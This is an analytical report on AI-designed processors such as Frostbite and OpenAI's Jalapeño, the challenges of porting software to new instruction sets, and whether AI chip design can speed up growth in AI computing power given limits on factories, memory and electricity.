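A new processor with an old instruction set can run decades of existing software. *Building z86* (2026), by retro-computing enthusiast nand2mario, describes an x86 core for FPGAs that was started in June 2026. By December, it could boot Windows 95, Windows NT 4.0 and 32-bit Linux, and play the 1996 game Quake at 35 frames per second. The old software also helped with testing, because an operating system exercises a processor in many ways that short test programs don't.

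A new instruction set needs a compiler before it can run programs written in existing languages. For a conventional design, engineers usually add a new final stage to an existing compiler such as LLVM, which then handles C, Rust and several other languages. This is much harder for Frostbite because LLVM's intermediate code assumes a memory that any part of a program can read and change. A translator could represent the whole memory as one value that each operation passes to the next. The program would give correct results, but most of its operations would run one at a time, losing the parallelism the chip was built for. Software that translates compiled x86 programs would have the same problem.

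The *operating system* shares the processor between programs, stops them from interfering with each other, and controls devices. Much of it manages data that many programs use and change, such as files and network connections. Interaction nets have no shared variables, so an operating system for Frostbite would have to pass this data around or use special hardware features for it.

Programs also depend on *libraries*, collections of ready-made routines. Many of the fastest libraries, such as those for video and encryption, contain code written by hand for one instruction set. Web browsers also generate machine code for x86 or Arm while they run.

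Debugging would change too. A programmer normally pauses a program at one line, looks at its variables and steps to the next. A net may be rewriting a dozen pairs at once, and its nodes no longer look much like the programmer's code, so a debugger would have to trace them back to the lines they came from. But Frostbite's programmers would avoid the bugs that come from threads and locks.

### What happened to Itanium

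Intel and Hewlett-Packard announced in 1994 that they would develop a new 64-bit architecture together, and the first Itanium processor arrived in 2001. Like Frostbite, Itanium relied on the compiler to find and mark instructions that could run in parallel, instead of using out-of-order circuitry to find them as the program ran. This was difficult for compilers, partly because they couldn't predict how long each load from memory would take.

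The first Itanium could run old x86 programs, but only slowly. In 2003 AMD released Opteron, which extended x86 to 64 bits and ran the old programs at full speed. Customers could buy it for the software they already had and move to 64-bit versions whenever they liked. Intel adopted AMD's extension the following year.

Itanium had Windows, Linux, commercial compilers and two large companies behind it, none of which Frostbite has. Software suppliers still had to decide whether its sales justified another version of their products. Red Hat and Microsoft dropped Itanium from new releases, and in 2011 Oracle announced it would stop developing its database for the processor. Hewlett-Packard had to go to court to make Oracle continue. Documents from the case showed that Hewlett-Packard had agreed to pay Intel about $690 million to keep Itanium going until 2017. The last chips shipped in 2021.

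Other changes of instruction set have gone better. Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to Arm in 2020, with a translator that ran old programs well enough while developers prepared new versions. Apple controlled both the computers and the operating system, and Arm already had good compilers. RISC-V is a conventional instruction set that any company may use free of charge, but it started from nothing at Berkeley in 2010. Debian, a major version of Linux, did not officially support it until August 2025.

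### Can agents port the software?

Agents could shorten this work considerably. They have already written firmware and kernels for Redwood, and porting suits them because they can run the old program on an ordinary computer and check that the new version gives the same results.

Two projects, both on conventional instruction sets, show how far agents had got by early 2026. In October 2025, Google reported that it had made about 30,000 of its applications run on Arm as well as x86. It tested an agent on 245 porting changes that engineers had made earlier, and the agent fixed the failing tests 30% of the time. Google's engineers had found that compilers handled most of the translation, and that tests, build systems and gradually rolling out the new versions took more of their time.

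In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic described a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that 16 Claude agents had written for about $20,000. It could build Linux for x86, Arm and RISC-V. But the programs it produced ran slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with all GCC optimisations switched off. The agents also needed GCC to find their mistakes. They compiled most of Linux with GCC and the remaining files with their own compiler, so they could trace a failure to those files. Frostbite has no established compiler that agents could use in this way.

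The models available in December 2026 are much stronger, so both results probably understate what agents can do now. But an agent has to do more than translate code for Frostbite. To benefit from the chip, it may have to replace a sequential algorithm with a parallel one and avoid copying large amounts of data. The company's 25 test programs show that this is possible for short programs, but a database with millions of lines would be a far better test.

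Cheaper porting would bring in the largest users first. If Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per joule, the figure for the held-out programs, it would save 74% of the electricity. A company that spends $10 million a year on electricity for one program would save $7.4 million a year. If porting the program cost $20 million, the company would recover its money in 2.7 years. If agents did the work for $2 million, it would take just over three months. A company that spends $100,000 a year on electricity would need 27 years even at the lower price. Smaller users would have to wait until somebody else had ported the software they use.

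Some obstacles have little to do with programming. Agents can't port a commercial program if its owner keeps the source code private, and banks and hospitals want their software suppliers to support the new version for years. Oracle wanted to stop developing its database for Itanium even though it already had a working version.

### What Architect Labs plans to do

TechSpot reports that Architect Labs will next set up a public "playground", where anyone can run programs on an FPGA version of Frostbite. The company also plans to compare the design with more processors, get an operating system running on it, and release the RTL and the instruction set.

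The playground would let outsiders look for errors and count clock cycles on programs the company didn't choose. FPGAs can't settle the dispute about efficiency, but releasing the RTL would help because other teams could lay out Frostbite and an open conventional core with the same tools.

Supporting an operating system is the most ambitious of these plans. Frostbite could reach users sooner as a companion to a conventional processor, which would run Linux and send suitable programs to Frostbite, much as a PC sends work to its graphics card. Nvidia changes the instruction set of its graphics processors from one generation to the next, but few programmers notice because Nvidia's software translates their programs for each chip.

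Frostbite's software also depends on Vine, whose developer, Tendrils Compute, is planning a rival chip. Publishing the instruction set would reduce this risk by letting other groups write compilers for Frostbite. RISC-V attracted many developers because they didn't have to rely on one company's survival, and a young startup's licence needs to offer similar reassurance.

In its launch statement, which Manufacturing Business Technology published as *New Firm Emerges from Stealth*, the company says it wants to extend its AI system to compilers, runtimes and system software, and eventually to the AI models that run on its chips. According to The Next Web, the company expected in June that designs from its system would tape out on leading-edge processes before the end of 2026.

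### Who would gain and who would lose

Firms with one large workload have the most to gain. A robot maker or AI lab often controls all the software its chip will run, so it may need only a few programs and none from outside suppliers. Architect Labs wants to create what it calls a "designless" industry, in which such firms bring a workload and receive a chip without bearing the risk of a failed tape-out. Someone must still bear that risk, and the company's $24 million in seed funding might not cover even one leading-edge mask set, which costs tens of millions of dollars.

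The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Architect Labs wants to win custom-chip business from Broadcom and Marvell, which together earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Cheaper design would make it easier for their customers to do more of the design work themselves, but Broadcom and Marvell also supply proven high-speed connections and manufacturing experience. OpenAI says its own models helped it take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and it still relied on Broadcom to implement the silicon. Broadcom and Marvell can use AI agents too, so they may keep their customers and finish each chip with fewer people.

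Makers of design tools are in a stronger position than the engineers who use them, because agents need the same simulators and layout software. SemiAnalysis notes that chip factories specify which tools their customers must use for a tape-out. According to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, all three companies now offer their own agents for long tasks. A customer who replaces ten engineers with many agents may run these tools far more often, and the tool makers could charge by use instead of by engineer.

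The effect on engineers' jobs depends largely on how many more chips companies decide to make. Wong and colleagues report that a third of US semiconductor workers are over 55 and that companies can't hire verification engineers fast enough. They estimate that chips become about 50% more complex each year while designers become only 20% more productive. At those rates, the work per chip grows by 25% a year (1.5/1.2 = 1.25), so a 90% cut in labour would offset about ten years of growth. Agents could therefore relieve a shortage for some time before they caused many layoffs. Beginners may be affected sooner, because they traditionally learn by writing the RTL and tests that agents now write.

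### The architect's job

*What the Architect Owns* argues that computer architects will spend less time producing designs and more time deciding what agents should design and which results to trust. An architect may let agents explore early ideas with little supervision, then demand stronger evidence as the design gets closer to tape-out. A person has to make the final decision, because a model can't be held accountable for a faulty chip.

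Much of the new work would be writing down what experienced people know. A packaging engineer may know that a certain way of dividing a chip will disrupt its power supply, and a compiler engineer may know that the compiler can't handle a proposed data layout. Human designers ask such colleagues for advice, but an agent may produce a design that is excellent by the agent's own measurements and still breaks a rule nobody gave it. In OpenAI's tests on small cores, models left out features in much the same way.

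The chapter also warns that reviewers need the power to stop a project in time. It cites cancer trials in which doctors used a published method to choose patients' chemotherapy. Two outside statisticians found that the underlying data was mislabelled and the method worthless, but they had no authority over the trials, and 117 patients had enrolled by the time their objections prevailed. In chip design, a reviewer would need the power to block a tape-out.

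Some would call this too cautious, since agents already check many details that people no longer have time to read. The chapter does support extensive automation wherever mistakes do little harm, as in Frostbite's first proposal. An error in the instruction set would do much more harm once other people had written software for it, since correcting it could break their programs.

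## Whether AI-designed chips speed up AI's own computing power

AI companies stand to gain from cheaper chip design, and they also build the models that do the designing. Better models could design better chips, which could then run even better models. The speed of this cycle depends on its slowest steps and on how much each round improves the chips and models.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, described three such cycles in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities driven by AI's own work.

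- In the *software loop*, AI improves the algorithms and code behind AI systems, so the same chips produce more capable models.
- In the *chip-technology loop*, AI improves the chips themselves, including the processes used to make them.
- In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots increase the number of chips that factories make.

New code can run on existing chips the day it is finished, but a factory has to make a newly designed chip before anyone can use it. Making more chips usually requires more factories.

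Frostbite and OpenAI's Jalapeño are both part of the chip-technology loop. Jalapeño contributes more directly because it runs AI models, whereas Frostbite is a general-purpose processor.

A loop between AI and chip design reinforces itself only if better chips make the next gain larger or bring it sooner. If every chip generation does twice as much work per joule as the last and arrives 30 months later, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/30) = 1.32 a year, but each doubling takes just as long as the one before. Chips improved steadily for decades while people designed them, so growth alone doesn't show that a loop is reinforcing itself.

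### The case for a fast loop

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue this loop. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, the company had raised $335 million by January, at a valuation of $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees. Goldie said the company would first speed up chip design for other companies, and might later build its own chips, train its own models and let the two evolve together.

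Ricursive's founders argue that slow chip design holds back AI. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* calls it the critical bottleneck, and Radical Ventures says Ricursive aims to cut design time from a few years to a few weeks. Both firms have invested in Ricursive, so they have reason to be optimistic.

There are still good arguments for the idea. Fast design would reduce the guesswork that Architect Labs complains of and let researchers adjust a model and its chip together. Agents could also supply far more design labour. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the field, puts the industry's design labour costs above $80 billion a year and reports that about 53% of chip companies struggle to recruit engineers who know the advanced tools.

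Shortages of other resources can also strengthen the case for using AI to design chips, even though they slow the delivery of those chips. For example, a company that can't get more electricity can still do 1.5 times as much computing if its next chips do 1.5 times as much work per joule.

In November, Ricursive Intelligence released Ripple-65B, a language model it had trained from scratch. A variant powers the company's chip-design platform. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says the purpose is to "begin closing the loop" between models and hardware. So far the company has fitted the model to existing chips, choosing an architecture that runs efficiently on Nvidia's hardware. To close the loop, it would also need to run its models on chips that those models had helped design.

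Ripple also shows how much software can contribute. In tests on smaller models, changes to the architecture, training method and data reduced the computing needed for a given level of coding performance by a factor of up to 16. That is far more than one generation of chips usually provides, but the comparison covers only coding, and the new training data contained much more code.

OpenAI (2026) makes a broader argument, describing a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, then to better products and more revenue, which pays for more infrastructure. Friar adds in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI progresses fastest when chips, software and models improve together. But much of this cycle depends on sales. A company that bought every chip from Nvidia could also reinvest its revenue, so OpenAI's growth alone wouldn't show that AI-designed chips were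 speeding up AI.

Some in the industry doubted that the process could soon run without people. Div Garg, who runs a startup called AGI, told the New York Times in January that AI systems for improving AI worked well for very specific tasks. Frostbite's agents have since taken on a much broader task, but people still chose the goal and the test programs.

### How long Jalapeño took

Jalapeño is the best real example of the chip-technology loop, because AI helped design it and it has been manufactured. OpenAI says the design took nine months, but Shan, Xie and Nanos count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

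Both periods end at the tape-out in November 2025, but they start at different points. OpenAI counts from the "initial design", which would be around February 2025. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024, and say design work began then too. The two accounts may differ on whether early planning counts as design. OpenAI uses the phrase "from design to production" in a headline point of its announcement, but according to the text below it, the nine months ended at tape-out.

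The table puts the reported dates together. The months are approximate.

| Stage | Date | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| First team members hired | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Initial design, by OpenAI's count | February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| Tests on the first chips begin | May 2026 | 22 |
| First performance results | August 2026 | 25 |
| First planned use in data centres | End of 2026 | 29 |
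| Most of the planned output | End of 2027 | 41 |

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems to be in place in 2026. So more than half of the time between the first hiring and large-scale supply comes after tape-out.

Shan and colleagues see the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. But they credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally strong team as well, and Broadcom contributed its experience in turning designs into silicon. The models available in early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. Without a similar project that didn't use AI, it is hard to tell how many months the models saved.

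AI's contribution after tape-out is easier to see. A new chip needs new kernels, and OpenAI reports that its team used AI to get three additional models running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Jalapeño's software also improved much faster than its chip technology. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks as the software improved, while a revised version of the chip, with about 25% better performance per watt, was still in the factory.

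### How efficient Jalapeño is

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public test of how efficiently a system answers requests to AI models.

| AI model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 |

These results come from working chips, unlike Frostbite's 4.59-fold figure. But OpenAI calculated them from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño used at most 550 watts in the tests, so its true lead may be larger or smaller, depending on how much power the Nvidia chips drew.

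The ratings also leave out the rest of the system. The 128 chips in a full Jalapeño system are rated at about 90 kilowatts in total, but Shan and colleagues report that the whole system, including ordinary processors and networking, draws roughly 160 kilowatts.

They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin generation a fairer comparison because it uses the same advanced type of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than the best published Rubin results from July, and about the same amount per dollar. It did so without a technique for predicting several tokens at once, which the Rubin results used.

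However, OpenAI supplied the figures, though the analysts watched the InferenceX runs in its laboratory. The test used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to optimise for than an agent's long series of requests. Rubin's software was still immature. Rubin systems had begun to reach customers by August, and Nvidia may have something better by the time most Jalapeño chips arrive.

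Only part of Jalapeño's lead can be due to AI. The chip uses a newer manufacturing process and newer memory than Blackwell, and people designed its architecture. OpenAI's models reduced the area of some arithmetic circuits by roughly a tenth. The size of the lead is therefore weak evidence of how much another round of AI design would improve efficiency.

There is also no feedback loop yet, because the models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI was already far into work on the second generation in August, before any Jalapeño systems had entered service. Agents running on Jalapeño probably couldn't do much of the design work until the third generation.

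Architect Labs has shown on a very small scale that a chip can help design its successor, by running a model on its FPGA version of Redwood that helps design the next version. The experiment doesn't show that this cycle speeds anything up, because the same model would run faster on an ordinary graphics card.

### Illustration: cutting design from 18 months to one

Suppose a new chip generation takes 30 months, of which design takes 18 and manufacturing, testing and installation take 12. If AI reduces design to one month, the whole cycle takes 13 months:

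30 / 13 = 2.3

The design stage is 18 times as fast, but the cycle is only 2.3 times as fast.

These assumptions are close to the reported figures. 虎嗅网 reports that design usually takes 18 to 24 months and that AI is reducing this to under a year. Jalapeño's cycle, from the first hiring to the first planned use, is about 29 months, with 16 before tape-out and 13 after. If the cycle is measured until most of the planned output has arrived, it is 41 months, with 25 after tape-out. Cutting the 16 months before tape-out to one would then make the cycle only 41/26 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

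The next table shows how efficiency would grow if each generation did twice as much work per joule as the last, and each design had to wait for the previous chip to enter service.

| Design time | Whole cycle | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 30 months | 1.32 times |
| 9 months | 21 months | 1.49 times |
| 1 month | 13 months | 1.90 times |
| None | 12 months | 2 times |

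Once chip design takes a month, reducing that time to zero would speed up progress only a little. Further acceleration would have to come from faster manufacturing and installation, or from larger gains with each chip generation.

Companies can release chips more often by overlapping generations, as OpenAI does. A company that starts a new design every six months can release a chip every six months, even if each takes 13 months. Cheap design makes this more affordable, although the company still has to pay for masks for every chip. But overlapping doesn't shorten the wait before a new chip can help design another one. The designers also have to start the next chip before they have measurements from the last.

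Doubling efficiency every 13 months may also be unrealistic, because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing processes, which arrive only every few years. SemiWiki reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, expects its A14 process to use 25% to 30% less power than its N2 process at the same speed. A14 chips would therefore do 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028.

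If a better process supplies a factor of 1.4 every 30 months, the design has to supply the other 2/1.4 = 1.43 to double efficiency. With a 13-month design cycle but no change in the pace of new processes, the yearly growth is

1.43^(12/13) × 1.4^(12/30) = 1.59

instead of 1.90. AI could speed up research on manufacturing too, and Davidson and colleagues include this in the chip-technology loop. But such research needs physical experiments, so it can't go as fast as the design work.

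### Factories, memory and power

A finished chip design adds no computing power until a factory has the capacity to make it. TSMC manufactures Jalapeño as well as the leading chips from Nvidia and AMD. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Wang (2026) quotes TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying in June that demand had outstripped supply and that the company was trying "not to become the bottleneck".

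박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that by October, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Demand exceeded supply even after the company allowed for its customers' finances, the pace of data-centre construction and the availability of electricity. TSMC has historically increased its total capacity by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Most of the new capacity will go to advanced processes, so capacity for AI chips can grow faster than the total.

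SemiWiki quotes Wei saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and that production then takes another one to two years to ramp up. Focus Taiwan reports a similar remark about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for new chip factories. TSMC may be able to go faster at sites it already uses. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company announced in October another 3-nanometre factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later.

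TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. Even so, TechSoda expected supply to stay tight for about three years from April in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. The chip-production loop would have to shorten construction, which faster circuit design doesn't do.

Better designs can still get more computing from the same wafers. Suppose the number of wafers for AI chips grows by 8% a year, and the work per wafer grows 1.59 times a year, the rate calculated above for work per joule. Each year's new chips would then have 1.08 × 1.59 = 1.72 times the computing power of the previous year's, mostly because of better designs and processes.

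Memory could stop AI-designed chips from speeding up AI's own computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that each Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce type that sits next to the processor. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. At 160 kilowatts per system, that is 625 systems with 80,000 chips in total, which need about 17 million gigabytes of this memory. A better arithmetic circuit wouldn't reduce that amount, because the chips would still have to hold the same AI models.

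Memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 capacity by August, according to Han (2026) in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. The head of Team Group, a memory module maker, expects supply and demand to balance no earlier than late 2028, according to Herbst (2026) in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.

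Suppliers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The long-term agreements are stronger evidence, since buyers have committed themselves. But shortages can end quickly. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value by late October, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to the risk of overcapacity.

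AI could also reduce the need for memory. Compression circuits like VerTQ, which Verkor's agent designed, would let the same memory serve more users or longer texts.

Electricity is the limit that better chips relieve most directly. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's computing is limited by data-centre power, rather than by money or floor space, and that new grid connections often take longer than new hardware. This is why some companies build their own gas turbines next to their data centres. If a company has 100 megawatts of electricity for its systems, chips that do twice as much work per joule double its computing power, provided it can get enough wafers and memory for them. If it can get memory for only half of the new chips, it ends up with about the computing power it started with and leaves a lot of its electricity unused.

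### Illustration: a better CPU in an AI server

Frostbite would relieve the power limit only slightly, because it is a CPU, a general-purpose processor, and most of an AI server's power goes elsewhere. Suppose CPUs draw 10% of the power, and a new design makes them 4.59 times as efficient, the gain in Frostbite's pre-silicon tests. The server would then need

0.9 + 0.1/4.59 = 0.922

of its old power for the same work. It could do 1/0.922 = 1.085 times as much work per joule, an improvement of about 8%. Even CPUs that used no power at all would improve the whole server by only 11%.

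The Jalapeño system's power use supports the assumed 10%. According to Shan and colleagues, its 16 host trays draw 31 of the system's 161 kilowatts in normal use, or 19%. Each tray holds two AMD processors, along with memory, storage and network equipment. AMD rates the largest processors of this type at 500 watts, so 32 of them would draw about 16 kilowatts, or 10% of the total. If everything in the host trays became 4.59 times as efficient, which a new CPU couldn't achieve, the gain would be 18%.

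The size of Frostbite's lead hardly affects this result. With the 3.83-fold figure for the held-out programs, the improvement is still about 8%. Cutting the power draw of the 128 Jalapeño chips by 14% would save about as much electricity.

Chip-designing agents may benefit more from efficient CPUs than other AI systems do. They spend much of their time waiting for simulators and layout tools, which run mainly on CPUs. But these tools are large conventional programs, so someone would first have to port them to Frostbite.

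### How far efficiency can go

In principle, chips could become far more energy-efficient. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At its rated power and top speed, Jalapeño uses 700 / (13.4 × 10¹⁵) = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit arithmetic operation, about 18 million times as much. The true gap is smaller because an operation handles many bits, but it is still very large.

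Practical limits come much sooner. Designers can't keep lowering the voltage, because at low voltages transistors become slow and don't switch off fully. Chips also use energy to move data along wires and to and from memory, and a better multiplier doesn't reduce that energy use.

Each gain may also be harder to find than the last. If the first AI-designed generation improved efficiency by 100% and each later gain were half the previous one, the total improvement would never exceed 4.8-fold. If every generation instead added 50%, ten generations would bring a 58-fold improvement. Nobody knows yet which pattern is closer to the truth, because no company has released a series of chips that AI largely designed.

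### What would show the loop taking hold

The most useful measure is the time from the start of a design to large-scale supply. For Jalapeño, it is about 41 months if production goes to plan. If OpenAI's next chips reach similar volumes in half that time, AI will have sped up more than the design stage. Another record-breaking tape-out followed by a two-year wait for large-scale supply would be much weaker evidence of a wider speedup.

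Researchers could also test whether more AI produces better chips by giving agents the same specification and tools but different computing budgets, then comparing the finished layouts. If doubling the budget brought large gains in one generation and hardly any in the next, the loop would be running out of improvements. In OpenAI's tests on small processor cores, newer models produced better designs with a similar number of tokens, which is some evidence that better AI leads to better chips.

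The claim that better chips lead in turn to better designs still needs evidence. OpenAI could publish how much of the design work for its third generation ran on Jalapeño, and what the agents achieved with the extra computing power. To separate AI's contribution from ordinary progress, a comparison should use chips made with the same process and type of memory. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin come close, but Nvidia also uses AI in its design work.

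Finally, total computing power would have to grow faster than the supply of wafers, memory and electricity can explain. If AI companies design chips in weeks but their computing power still rises and falls with deliveries from TSMC and SK Hynix, production will be limiting that growth.
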